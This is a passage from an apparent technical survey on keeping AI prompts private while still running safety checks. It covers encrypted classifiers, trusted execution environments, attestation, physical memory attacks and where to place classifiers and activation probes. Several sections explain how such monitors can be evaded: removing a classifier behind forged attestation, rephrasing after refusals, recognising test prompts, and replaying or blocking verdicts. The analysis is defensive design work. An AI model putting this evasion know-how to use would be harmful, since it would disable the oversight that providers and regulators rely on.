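These figures give a rough idea of what an encrypted safety classifier of the same size would cost. If a normal check costs a hundredth of a cent, checking a million conversations costs $100, or $60,000 at 600 times the price. A classifier that outputs a single label avoids most of the wait for new tokens, but it still has to process the whole prompt. Some classifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and 20 tokens of reasoning would take ten seconds at Bel-0's speed. By contrast, a TEE adds less than 1% to the response time of a 32-billion-parameter model with long prompts, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025).

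A provider that offered a powerful model through FHE today would also lose its existing safeguards, because neither its classifiers nor its staff could read the sessions. It would have to run the classifiers on ciphertext too, and then find a way to decrypt their results.

### An encrypted check for AI agents

A much smaller classifier is already fast enough to use. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026, *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*) built SealCall, a system that checks what an AI agent is about to do. In their example, an office agent may read internal prices but may send a customer only the public quotation. An outside security company could judge whether an email breaks this rule, but it would normally have to see the prices, the customer's name and the user's instructions.

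In SealCall, the agent proposes an action, such as sending an email. A controller that the user trusts reads the action, the instructions and the relevant history, and condenses them into a list of numbers that roughly represents their meaning. It encrypts the list with CKKS and sends it to the security company's server. The server compares the list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns an encrypted similarity score for each. The controller decrypts the scores and blocks the action if the highest exceeds a threshold. It also checks that the agent hasn't changed the action in the meantime.

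Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 actions from two public collections of agent tasks, of which 535 were unsafe. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.840. It wrongly blocked 11% of the safe actions, and the figures imply that it caught about five in six of the unsafe ones. Encryption did not change any of the 760 decisions they checked against the unencrypted calculation.

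In a typical setup, with 16 examples of 256 numbers each, the encrypted comparison took 0.176 seconds on one core of an ordinary Intel processor. That is about 9,000 times as long as the same comparison without encryption, which took 19 millionths of a second. A check took 0.66 seconds on average, including the controller's preparation but not network delays.

The tests give less reason to trust SealCall's decisions. Logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, scored 0.913 on the same information and ran about four times faster under encryption. When the researchers set the threshold to limit false alarms, SealCall scored 0.812, while a version of logistic regression that saw only the name of the tool the agent requested scored 0.846. So on these tasks, a classifier can often get the answer from the type of action alone. The researchers also wrote 80 sets of four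 cases in which the proposed action stayed the same but a detail of the user's permission changed, such as the authorised recipient. SealCall did not get all four cases right in any set.

The controller could also easily store the 16 examples and do the comparison itself, without a server. It already does all the language processing, which takes most of the time, and the examples would fill only about 16 kilobytes unencrypted. Keeping them on the server doesn't protect them from the controller. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a controller can reconstruct the examples by sending specially chosen lists, and 256 lists would be enough. The main benefit of using the server is that the security company can keep the examples up to date.

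SealCall lets the user's side decrypt the verdict. This suits its purpose, because the user wants to know if the agent is about to leak prices or follow instructions hidden in a web page. However, a malicious server could return false scores, and the researchers say that preventing this would require a further mechanism to prove the computation correct. SealCall also doesn't protect a provider against the user, who controls both the list of numbers submitted and the resulting decision.

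### Rules that are cheap enough to check

Checking encrypted content against rules about short, well-defined pieces of data is close to practical. A user's computer can prove in a fraction of a second that a domain name is not on a blocklist. A company could use a similar proof to ensure that its agents contact only approved websites. Proofs that use regular expressions can cover card numbers and similar data, but they require more computation for long messages. A server can also use private set intersection to check a file's hash against a list, as Apple planned to do with photos.

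Small classifiers that mostly multiply and add are also practical to run under FHE. SealCall shows that such a check can take less than a second, an acceptable delay before an agent sends an email or deletes a file. But a language model must first turn the text into numbers, and if it runs on the user's device, a dishonest user can submit the numbers for a harmless prompt instead. The provider would need a proof that the model produced the submitted numbers from the real prompt. The proof would only have to cover a small model, since the one SealCall uses has about 33 million parameters.

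Rules that require a large model to read the text are not yet practical to apply to ciphertext in everyday use. These rules cover most of what providers look for, such as whether the engineer's question about remote access is part of an attack, or whether a chemistry question is a step towards a weapon. Belfort hopes that by 2029 purpose-built chips will help make its encrypted cloud service more efficient than running a model on one's own computer. If it succeeds, a provider could run a large-model classifier on ciphertext, but the provider would still need the user's cooperation, or a share of the key, to read the result.

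## Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing avoids the slowdown of computing on ciphertext. The provider's server decrypts the prompt inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and runs a large model on it there at close to normal speed. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, says such a system must meet three requirements together: nobody can copy data off the machine, the machine runs exactly the software the user expects, and the user gets proof of the machine's state without access to the hardware.

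### Isolated memory on the processor and the GPU

Cloud companies usually run software in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, features of recent server processors, prevent this by encrypting the virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. An administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext. The data is plaintext only inside the processor, where the computation happens.

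*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) compares TDX with Intel's older SGX, which protects one program instead of a whole virtual machine. TDX requires users to trust more software, including an entire operating system. But ordinary AI software runs in TDX almost unchanged, and the researchers found it much easier to work with.

Large models also need a GPU. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has a confidential mode that encrypts prompts and answers as they travel between the GPU and the protected virtual machine. This mode also blocks other devices from accessing the GPU's memory. According to Chrapek and colleagues, the H100 does not encrypt that memory or the fast links between H100s. Its successor, the B100, encrypts both.

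Many accelerators have no confidential mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a workaround in which only the protected virtual machine may use the accelerator. Data passes unencrypted between the virtual machine and the accelerator, and the paper describes the approach as "not airtight".

### Measured start-up and the attestation report

Isolation does not help if the isolated program sends every prompt to the operator. The user therefore needs to know which program is inside, and the machine establishes this as it starts. Each stage computes a hash of the next stage before running it, and a protected register in the hardware combines the hashes:

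new value = H(old value ‖ H(next stage))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two items end to end. If the stages are the firmware, the operating system and the program that runs the model, the final value depends on all three and on their order. Later software can add to the register but cannot reset it, so a malicious program cannot erase the evidence that it was loaded. In real systems, several such values together make up the measurement.

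The program inside then creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the protected memory, can decrypt. Finally, the hardware signs an attestation report:

report = Sign_hw(measurement ‖ public key ‖ nonce)

The nonce is a random number used only once. The hardware signs with a key that the chip maker has certified, and the user's app can check the signature remotely.

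The signed report has to include the public key. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could run the approved program on one machine, pass on its genuine report, and attach the public key of a second machine that records everything. The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing a valid report months later.

If the hospital's engineer used a chatbot built this way, the app would do the following before sending the question about remote-access software.

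1. It checks that the report's signature leads back to a certificate from the chip maker, and that the chip's firmware has current security updates.
2. It looks up the measurement in a transparency log, a public record of software releases to which the provider can add entries but from which it cannot remove any unnoticed.
3. It checks that the nonce is fresh.
4. It encrypts the question to the public key in the report.

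The log lets the provider update its software without updating every user's app. It also prevents the provider from secretly serving one person a special version, because the app rejects any version missing from the log and everyone can see new entries. However, the log only records releases, so someone still has to examine them.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that nobody but the user, not even its own staff, can access the data, and that the servers keep nothing after they respond.

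The first version protects a whole server instead of a virtual machine. Apple built the servers around its own chips and removed the tools that administrators normally use to log in remotely or inspect a running system. The servers have no general-purpose logging, and only predefined records and statistics can leave them. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists published source code for the program that filters these records and for the program on the user's device that checks attestations. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, protects the decryption keys. It also creates a new storage key at each restart, which makes anything previously written to the data volume unreadable.

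The user's device encrypts each request to servers whose measurements appear in Apple's public log. The load balancers that distribute the requests cannot decrypt them. Apple promises to publish every production release for inspection within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it. A release could therefore handle requests for almost three months before outsiders can study it. The log entry preserves the evidence, so a company that released spying software would risk exposure, but the log would not stop the release. An advantage for a provider with a safety classifier is that it could log and deploy an urgent update on the same day.

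Apple also assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might break into a few servers, and tries to prevent the attacker from targeting a particular person. An outside company relays each request and hides the device's internet address. The device proves it is allowed to use the service by presenting a single-use credential that Apple signed without seeing it (a blind signature), so Apple can recognise the signature later but cannot tell whom it was for. These measures also remove the link between requests, which cross-session monitoring relies on.

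The device also encrypts each request for only a small group of servers. If there are 1,000 servers and each group has ten, an attacker who controls one server can decrypt about 1% of requests. If a person sends 100 requests, there is a 63% chance that the attacker can read at least one. The attacker would not know who sent it unless the prompt contained identifying details, which prompts often do, for instance in an email signature.

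In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors with TDX and on Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple does not rely on confidential computing alone. It also requires that outsiders be able to inspect all the software on the server, including the hypervisor's side, and keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. Google Cloud describes an open-source host system that the two companies built for this purpose. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation must rest on hardware from at least two independent makers. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported at the announcement that Apple would add the full protections gradually during beta testing.

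Apple promises to use a person's data only for that person's request. This promise, like a similar condition that Knodel and colleagues set, allows little misuse detection. An ordinary input classifier could perhaps count as part of answering the request, but an alert containing part of a prompt would break the promise.

### Anthropic's design and its two plaintext points

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) introduces the joint paper with Pattern Labs and sketches how Anthropic might apply its principles. Anthropic presented the work as early research and did not announce a product. The design is meant to keep users' data private and prevent theft of the model's weights, or parameters.

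Anthropic identifies two places where a prompt must exist as plaintext: the API server, which handles the request and turns the text into tokens, and the inference server, which runs the model. In the proposed design, the API server decrypts the incoming prompt, processes it and encrypts it again, so the inference server receives only ciphertext. A small program called the loader then decrypts the tokens, sends them to the accelerator and encrypts the answer.

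The loader runs in its own virtual machine, so most of the inference software never has access to plaintext, and engineers can change that software often without weakening the protection. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed after several engineers have reviewed them. The loader's measurement therefore identifies the loader and its signature rule, but not every program it may later run, so a user would still depend on Anthropic's review of those programs.

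The two documents also show that who checks the attestation matters as much as the attestation itself. In PCC, the user's device checks it. In Anthropic's sketch, a keyserver checks it and releases decryption keys only to a machine with an acceptable attestation report. If the provider runs the keyserver, the provider decides which reports are acceptable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over a company's cloud administrator account and edits the rule for releasing keys. The intruder can then decrypt everything the rule protects, even though the hardware works as designed. Anthropic says it is exploring designs in which other parties validate the code and run their own keyservers.

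Anthropic's sketch has weaker hardware protection than PCC, because in mid-2025 not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. Anthropic planned to rely on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and hypervisors in the meantime. It also mentioned a possible safeguard against misuse, in which the loader would run a prompt only if a safety classifier had signed it. Removing the classifier would then stop the model from answering, whereas an ordinary system would keep answering unchecked.

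### OpenPcc

Apple makes the chips in its PCC servers, certifies them, writes the software and sells the devices that check the servers. *OpenPcc* (2026) objects that Apple is therefore vouching for itself. It proposes a similar system on hardware that anyone can buy or rent, where Intel and Nvidia vouch for the machines and all the source code is available. An outsider could compile that code and check that its measurement matches the published one.

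The OpenPcc server creates a key pair inside a TDX virtual machine when it starts. Intel's attestation service checks evidence from the processor and the GPU, then issues one signed token that covers both. The token contains a hash of the service's nonce concatenated with the server's public key. The user's program checks Intel's signature, compares the token's contents with its own rules, and recomputes the hash to make sure the key belongs to the attested machine. A gateway stores the token for about five minutes so the server does not have to repeat the whole procedure for each request.

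The prototype is less strict than the design. Its client accepts machines that Intel has labelled "OutOfDate", which lack security updates, possibly for known flaws. The security analysis assumes the measurements cover the operating system and the application, but the measurement named among the client's checks covers only the virtual machine's firmware. If the client checked nothing else, it would miss an altered inference program. The server also keeps the same key until it restarts, so anyone who recorded its traffic and later stole the key could decrypt every session since the last restart.

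*OpenPcc* compares its design with six others, including those of Apple, Google and Anthropic, and gives only its own design full marks on all seven properties. Some of the grades are doubtful. For example, the text criticises Google for controlling its own root of trust, but the table gives Google full marks for separating trust.

### What the protection costs

Checking a machine takes much longer than encrypting a prompt. In *OpenPcc*, a complete attestation took about two seconds, and the client's own checks took 1.5 milliseconds. Each attestation lasts five minutes, during which one user could receive about 200 answers of 128 tokens at the measured speed of 88 tokens a second. Attestation would therefore add an average of about 11 milliseconds per answer.

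The researchers ran Llama 3 8B on one H100 and compared OpenPcc with the same service without confidential computing. Across 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, the median delay before the first token rose by 6.7%, and the median speed of the later tokens fell by 3.8%. The first token took 29% longer for a single short prompt. For 64 prompts of 1,024 tokens each, the delay rose only from 2,700 to 2,722 milliseconds, because running the model took up nearly all the time.

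Chrapek and colleagues also found that confidential mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, by 4.4% to 7.5% on an H100 running the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. On a single Intel CPU, SGX reduced throughput by about 5% to 6% and TDX by about 6% to 11%. An ordinary virtual machine without any protection reduced it by 2% to 5%, so part of the TDX slowdown comes from virtualization rather than security. CPUs are far slower than GPUs but cheaper to rent, and for small jobs a confidential GPU could cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU.

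These results come from models that fit on one GPU. The largest hosted models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and must be divided among many chips. Because the direct links between H100s are unprotected, confidential data must travel through the CPU. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes a second between machines in confidential mode, compared with 40 without it. The B100 largely removes this obstacle by encrypting the links, but when Chrapek and colleagues wrote, no cloud company offered it in confidential mode, and they expected its memory encryption to add some overhead.

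Overhead on processors can rise sharply when a model no longer fits on one chip. When Chrapek and colleagues spread a model across two Intel processors, the overhead of TDX grew to between 12% and 24%, and that of SGX reached 230%. SGX's overhead was largely due to a software limitation, which engineers may be able to fix, that kept it from placing data in the memory nearest to the processor using it. The single-digit figures are therefore good evidence that overhead would be low for a small safety classifier, which easily fits on one GPU, but weaker evidence for the large model it guards.

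### What attestation proves

A valid report is a statement signed with the key of a chip that its maker has certified. It gives the measurement of the loaded software and the public key matching a private key that the software holds. If the chip works as designed and its signing key has remained secret, the engineer's app can use the report to identify which code will receive the question.

Remote attestation does not show whether the code is trustworthy. A program that sends every prompt to a third party could still have a valid measurement, so someone has to read the source code and establish that the running program was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which different people compile the same source code and get identical programs. If only one company can build the program, others cannot rule out that it added something. The compiler and third-party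 libraries can also introduce hidden code, and few organisations have time to audit them all.

Attestation reveals even less about a model's weights. If the measurement includes them, users can confirm that the provider has not replaced the model or the classifier, but they cannot tell from a hash how either behaves. A classifier with a hidden target would pass every check as long as its weights matched the log. If the measurement covers only the program that loads the weights, the provider can change the classifier without changing the measurement.

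An attestation report also describes the software at only one moment. The next release may behave differently, and an app that accepts any version in the log will accept it too. Users could insist on approving each release themselves, but they would lose the service whenever the provider updated its software, even to fix a security flaw.

### Valid reports from compromised systems

Engineers can also leave something important out of the measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives several examples from an audit of the TEE system Meta built for WhatsApp's AI features. The security company found 28 problems before launch, eight of them severe. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and decided not to address eight minor ones.

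One severe problem was that the system read some settings after taking its measurement. An insider at Meta could have used them to make the protected machine load code that recorded every message, while the report still showed the approved measurement. Another was that the system did not verify the tables that list the hardware for the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have added fake devices to these tables, and the operating system would have given them access to the protected memory. Meta now restricts the settings and verifies the tables during start-up.

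The audit also found errors in the client's checks. The app accepted the firmware version stated in the report, although compromised old firmware could report a newer one. The app now uses the version in AMD's certificate, which the firmware cannot forge. Nothing in the reports showed that they were recent, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and received messages from users indefinitely. Meta now ties each report to a random number from the user's connection.

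Trail of Bits concludes that these were mistakes in Meta's implementation, and that TEEs can support private AI if engineers take enough care. That conclusion seems fair, since Meta could fix the serious mistakes without new chips. But Trail of Bits warns that other systems probably contain similar mistakes, and most users have no way to find out.

### Physical attacks on the memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that no software update can fully prevent. All three use a small circuit board, called an interposer, that sits between the processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and Durham University built Battering RAM, which can redirect the processor's requests to different parts of the memory. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, which only observes memory traffic. TEE.fail, by researchers from the same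 two universities and the company Synkhronix, extended this approach to DDR5, the newer type of memory.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Hardware affected | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Reads and changes protected data on Intel; on AMD, hides a backdoor behind a valid measurement |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Extracts the key that signs attestation reports |
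| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Extracts secret keys, including Intel attestation keys |

The attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when a value repeats and, with enough repetitions at the right moments, work out a secret key. Intel's first SGX processors avoided this by mixing a changing counter into the encryption and checking that nobody had restored old data, but they protected a few hundred megabytes at most. Intel dropped both measures from its later server processors so that SGX could cover far more memory.

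TEE.fail also affects Nvidia's GPUs, although it does not attack them directly. A protected virtual machine on the CPU checks a confidential GPU and exchanges data with it. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge the CPU's part of the attestation evidence, so the user's data can end up on a GPU with its protections switched off.

Intel and AMD answered that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Their position is reasonable for a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers and other tenants. It is much less reassuring when the TEE is supposed to protect users from the operator, because the operator has physical access to the server.

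Trail of Bits reports that Meta had to add its own controls over which processors its system trusts, because AMD's protection does not fully cover advanced physical attacks. Meta also publishes the identities of authorised machines, so a key stolen from a second-hand processor is useless and an attacker has to reach a machine on the list. Apple's ledger of Google's hardware works the same way. For its own servers, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing the case, fits a switch that detects tampering, and has an outside observer monitor further checks at the data centre.

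Apple's requirement for two independent makers would also thwart an attacker who had stolen only one maker's attestation key. It helps less against an attacker who reads the memory, because some component must hold the prompt in plaintext for the model to process it, and breaking that component is enough. New chips could restore the counters in memory encryption, but the counters would take up memory and slow the processor, and servers already in use would remain vulnerable.

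### Lost secrecy and lost integrity

The effect of a broken TEE on safety checks depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can only read the memory, prompts are exposed, but the safety classifier still runs and can block an answer. The attacker may also copy the classifier and practise against it offline, as anyone can with a classifier on their own phone. If the attacker can change the software while keeping a valid attestation report, they can remove the classifier, and the model will answer requests it should have refused.

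Users might notice neither. The provider could also fail to notice that a classifier had been removed, since an absence of alerts could simply mean an absence of misuse. Providers can test for this with prompts that should trigger an alert, but an attacker who recognises the test prompts can make sure those still trigger alerts. Anthropic's proposed safeguard, in which the loader requires a classifier's signature, would reveal a missing classifier at once because the model would stop answering, but it would fail if an attacker compromised the loader.

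A loss of secrecy can lead to a loss of integrity, because someone who reads an attestation key out of memory can sign reports for any software, including software on an unprotected machine, until the chip maker revokes the key. A stolen decryption key may expose prompts recorded months earlier, while a forged report affects only requests sent after the forgery.

On the provider's own servers, the operator usually wants the safety classifier to work, so the greater risks to users are a loss of secrecy or a secret change that makes the classifier report more than it should. If a provider instead installs its model on a customer's computers, one of the uses that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the customer has physical access to the hardware and may be the one whose misuse the classifier is meant to prevent. A customer planning serious misuse could easily afford a $50 circuit board.

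*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers a related use of TEEs, letting outsiders restrict and monitor AI systems without reading users' data. Gloria Z writes that it is unclear whether the security assumptions are acceptable. These outsiders would depend heavily on the TEEs' integrity, because the supervised company might gain from switching off a check.

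### The dispute over end-to-end encryption

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* against treating TEEs as a solution for encrypted messaging. They are less worried about AI features that run entirely on the phone, but they question whether a TEE solves the problem for features that need a company's server.

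*AI Assistants*, a newsletter essay that summarises a research paper on the subject, agrees with Knodel and colleagues that secure hardware cannot replace encryption. It adds that TEE users depend on hardware supply chains and on vendors they would not otherwise have to trust. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post by someone who also wrote an ACLU article on Meta's system, calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing "shaky", especially when the adversary is as powerful as Meta.

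People who build or defend TEEs reply that encryption has weak points too. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on the forum of Flashbots, a blockchain research company, points out that cryptographers have no proof that AES, the most common encryption method, is secure. They trust it because it has gone unbroken for a long time. Encryption also depends on correct software and the hardware that runs it. The post predicts that TEEs will improve, and suggests combining devices from several manufacturers so that compromising one supply chain is not enough to break the system's security.

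This reply shows that the difference is one of degree, but it is large. AES has withstood decades of public attack, while the three physical attacks on TEEs appeared within weeks of each other and cost no more than a laptop. The phone that holds a person's encryption keys is also hardware, but the person carries it, whereas the TEE sits in a building that belongs to the company it is supposed to keep out.

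Apple partly agrees with the critics. It says complete end-to-end encryption "is not an option" for Private Cloud Compute (PCC) because the model needs to read the request, although it also describes the path from the device to its servers as end-to-end encrypted. Because hardware can be compromised, Apple uses layers of protection so that a broken chip exposes a few random requests instead of a chosen person's.

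EFF's objection is strongest for messaging, where a TEE would replace a guarantee that people already have. Users of hosted models have no such guarantee, because the provider can normally read everything. *AI Assistants* accepts that TEEs are a significant improvement over processing plaintext on an ordinary server. For the hospital's engineer, a well-built TEE would keep prompts from curious employees and most intruders, prevent accidental logging, and make it difficult for the provider to spy on one person unnoticed. A provider determined to read prompts and prepared to tamper with its own machines might still succeed.

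## Safety classifiers inside the trusted execution environment

A program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) can read prompts that the provider's staff cannot, so a provider that wants both privacy and misuse detection can run its safety classifier there. The provider can also run the classifier on an ordinary server or in a separate TEE, or build it into the model. The choice affects which programs see plaintext and what can happen when the classifier finds misuse.

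### On an ordinary server, before the TEE

The simplest design keeps the classifier on an ordinary server, where most providers run it today. The hospital engineer's question about remote-access software arrives over TLS, and the server decrypts it, runs the classifier and encrypts the question again for the TEE that holds the model. If the classifier finds misuse, the provider can refuse the request, end the session, close the account or show the text to a human reviewer. The provider can also change the classifier the same day without publishing anything.

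In this design, the provider has already read the question on its own server, so the TEE protects it only from whoever operates the machines behind that server. This is useful if the GPUs belong to another company, as many of the GPUs OpenAI uses do, but it doesn't support a claim that the provider cannot read prompts. The classifier also cannot check the model's reply unless the reply returns through the same server in readable form.

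An app can encrypt the question directly to the TEE, which prevents a classifier outside the TEE from reading it. The provider can still run checks that don't need the text before the encrypted question reaches the TEE, such as verifying a customer's identity, limiting the number of requests from an account or blocking a stolen payment card.

### In the same TEE as the model

A classifier in the model's own TEE can check both sides of the conversation.

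1. The program in the TEE decrypts the prompt, and the classifier labels it before the model starts.
2. If the prompt passes, the model begins its answer, and the classifier reads the new tokens together with the prompt.
3. The program encrypts each approved stretch of the answer and sends it to the user.
4. If the classifier objects at any point, the program follows the response written into its code.

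Running the classifier inside the trusted execution environment doesn't expose plaintext to any additional machine. When the classifier flags something, the least revealing response is to refuse and tell only the user. The provider can still see the length of the ciphertext, and a standard 30-word refusal is much shorter than a typical answer, so the program has to pad refusals to hide them.

If the provider never learns of refusals, a person can keep rephrasing a request until it succeeds. The program can count refusals and end the session after the third, for instance by erasing the session's key, but the person can start another session. The provider can act against the account only if the program sends it a signal. The code that sends the signal is part of the measured software, so anyone who can read the source code can see what leaves the TEE.

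A classifier in the same TEE adds to the software that users have to trust. If a bug in its error handling copied part of a prompt into a crash report, that would break the privacy promise even if the hardware worked perfectly. Each update to the classifier may also need its own entry in the transparency log.

### In a separate TEE

A provider can run the classifier in a separate TEE if it wants to update the classifier more often than the model, such as every week instead of every few months, or use one classifier for several models. Frontier models are already too large for a single TEE, as Gloria Z notes, so a separate TEE for the classifier adds less complexity than it would if the model fit in one.

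The model's TEE checks the classifier's attestation report, as a user's app would, and opens an encrypted connection. It then sends the exchange and receives a signed verdict. The signature has to cover a hash of the exchange and a fresh random number. Otherwise, an operator who controls the network between the two machines could record one "allowed" verdict and reuse it for every later request.

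The operator could also block the classifier's verdict from reaching the model's TEE. If the TEE answers without a verdict, the operator can disable the safety check this way. If the TEE withholds its answer when no verdict arrives, the operator can stop the service but cannot make it run unchecked. Anthropic's proposed loader would work this second way, running only prompts that a classifier had signed.

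Running the classifier on a second machine adds little delay. If it checks every 50 tokens, a 500-token answer needs ten round trips, which add 50 milliseconds in total if each takes 5 milliseconds. A more serious problem is that both machines hold plaintext, so an attacker who breaks into either one can read the exchange. The user's app must verify both machines or rely on the model's TEE to verify the classifier.

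A separate TEE can also belong to someone other than the provider. For example, the hospital could run its own classifier in one, and the model's TEE could require verdicts from both the hospital's classifier and the provider's. This would restore some of the control the hospital loses when encryption prevents its network filter from reading sessions.

### Probes on the model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the words. The simplest kind computes

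score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum w·h + b to a score between 0 and 1. If h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b is −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, and the score is about 0.73.

Probes take very little compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed. In a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 8,192 activations each, probes on every layer together need about 655,000 multiplications per token. The model itself needs about 70 billion, roughly 100,000 times as many.

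A probe may also catch coded requests that a small classifier would miss. To answer such a request, the model has to work out what it means, and a probe may detect that meaning in the model's activations. The probe can still make mistakes, and an attacker can look for wording that the model understands but the probe misses.

A probe has to run where the activations are. Sending activations to an ordinary server would largely defeat the purpose of the TEE, because someone with the model may be able to reconstruct the prompt from them. Sending them to a separate TEE is safer but takes a lot of bandwidth. At two bytes per number, the model in this example produces 1.3 megabytes of activations per token. Twenty-six conversations at 88 tokens a second each would reach the limit of 3 gigabytes a second that Chrapek and colleagues give for links between confidential machines. Sending one layer's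 activations would take an eightieth of that bandwidth.

The provider also has to retrain the probe whenever it changes the model, and an outside safety company cannot build one without access to the model's internals.

| Position | What reads the plaintext | Possible responses to misuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server before the TEE | The provider's server, and staff with access to it | Refuse, end the session, close the account, send the text to a reviewer | The provider can read every prompt |
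| Same TEE as the model | One protected program | Refuse, end the session, send a limited signal | More software for users to trust, and slower updates |
| Separate TEE | Two protected programs | The same, if the model's TEE enforces the verdict | More machines to attack and verify |
| Probe in the model | The model's own TEE | Refuse, end the session, send a limited signal or request a fuller check | Works with only one version of one model |

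### What current classifiers cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. The 2025 version had separate classifiers for prompts and replies. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

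*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. It reads the reply in the context of the prompt, because a harmful reply can look innocent by itself, for example if the user asked the model to replace the names of chemicals with the names of fruits. Running a large classifier on every whole exchange would take a lot of compute, so lightweight checks screen all traffic first and pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system also combines probes with classifiers that read the text.

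The new system uses about 40 times less compute than running the researchers' basic exchange classifier on everything, and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. To illustrate the saving with invented numbers, suppose that running the strong classifier on every exchange adds 40% to the model's compute. If a first stage adds 0.2% and passes only 2% of exchanges to the strong classifier, the total added is 0.2% + 0.02 × 40%, or 1%, which is 40 times less.

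A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million exchanges, some of which may be correct. The researchers tested the system with more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards. These are Anthropic's own results. The classifiers focus mainly on chemical, biological and similar weapons, so the figures may not apply to security questions like the engineer's.

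The two-stage design suits a TEE well. A probe can run beside the model and send only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier in a separate TEE. But the operator could see an encrypted message pass between the two machines, or notice that an answer took longer than usual, and learn which sessions were flagged even if the stronger classifier then cleared them. The model's TEE can hide this by sending a dummy message of the same size for each exchange that isn't flagged and delaying answers so that they all take equally long. The dummies use bandwidth, but the second TEE can discard them without running the classifier.

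### Evidence for users and for outsiders

The same attestation report can help a user confirm that nothing leaves the TEE except the answer and perhaps a safety signal, and help a regulator or other outsider confirm that the provider ran the safety check. It can do both if its measurement covers the classifier and every route by which data can leave.

Gloria Z argues that society can prevent AI misuse without giving up private AI, in an essay written during a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with dangers from advanced AI. The essay's views are not necessarily MIRI's. It proposes that a provider could send every run of a model through access controls, safety filters and audit logging, and use a TEE to prove to outsiders that it had done so, instead of collecting and reading chats.

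Gloria Z would ideally make misuse physically impossible, the way a weak motor prevents a robot from lifting more than five kilograms. A chip with one model's weights built permanently into its circuits would come close, but providers change their models too often for that to be practical. A TEE can run new software and still identify what is running.

The essay also argues that companies have a commercial reason to solve many of the technical problems that regulators would face. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil already use TEEs to offer private AI, and their customers' apps check attestation reports at the start of each session, much as an auditor would.

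This argument is stronger for users than for outsiders. The report contains the key for the engineer's session, which is the only one the engineer cares about. But a regulator cares about all sessions, including those on machines the provider has not disclosed. Valid reports from a thousand machines show that those machines run the classifier, but they don't rule out other machines without it. The provider could encrypt the model's weights and let an outside organisation release the key only to machines with the right measurement. However, the provider trained the model and could have kept an unencrypted copy. Gloria Z's larger goal is a verifiable data centre, and the essay describes the difficulty of auditing hardware as probably the biggest obstacle.

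### Proof-of-Guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that proves a safety check ran. They consider a developer who offers an AI agent to the public and claims to use a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's replies and actions. Users can't tell whether the developer has switched the guardrail off, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent.

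1. The developer starts a public "wrapper" program in a TEE. The wrapper contains an open-source guardrail, and the hardware measures both.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
3. A user sends a message, x. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail and produces a response, r.
4. The TEE signs a document containing the measurement and Hash(x, r).
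5. The user calculates the expected measurement from the public code, recomputes the hash and checks the signature.

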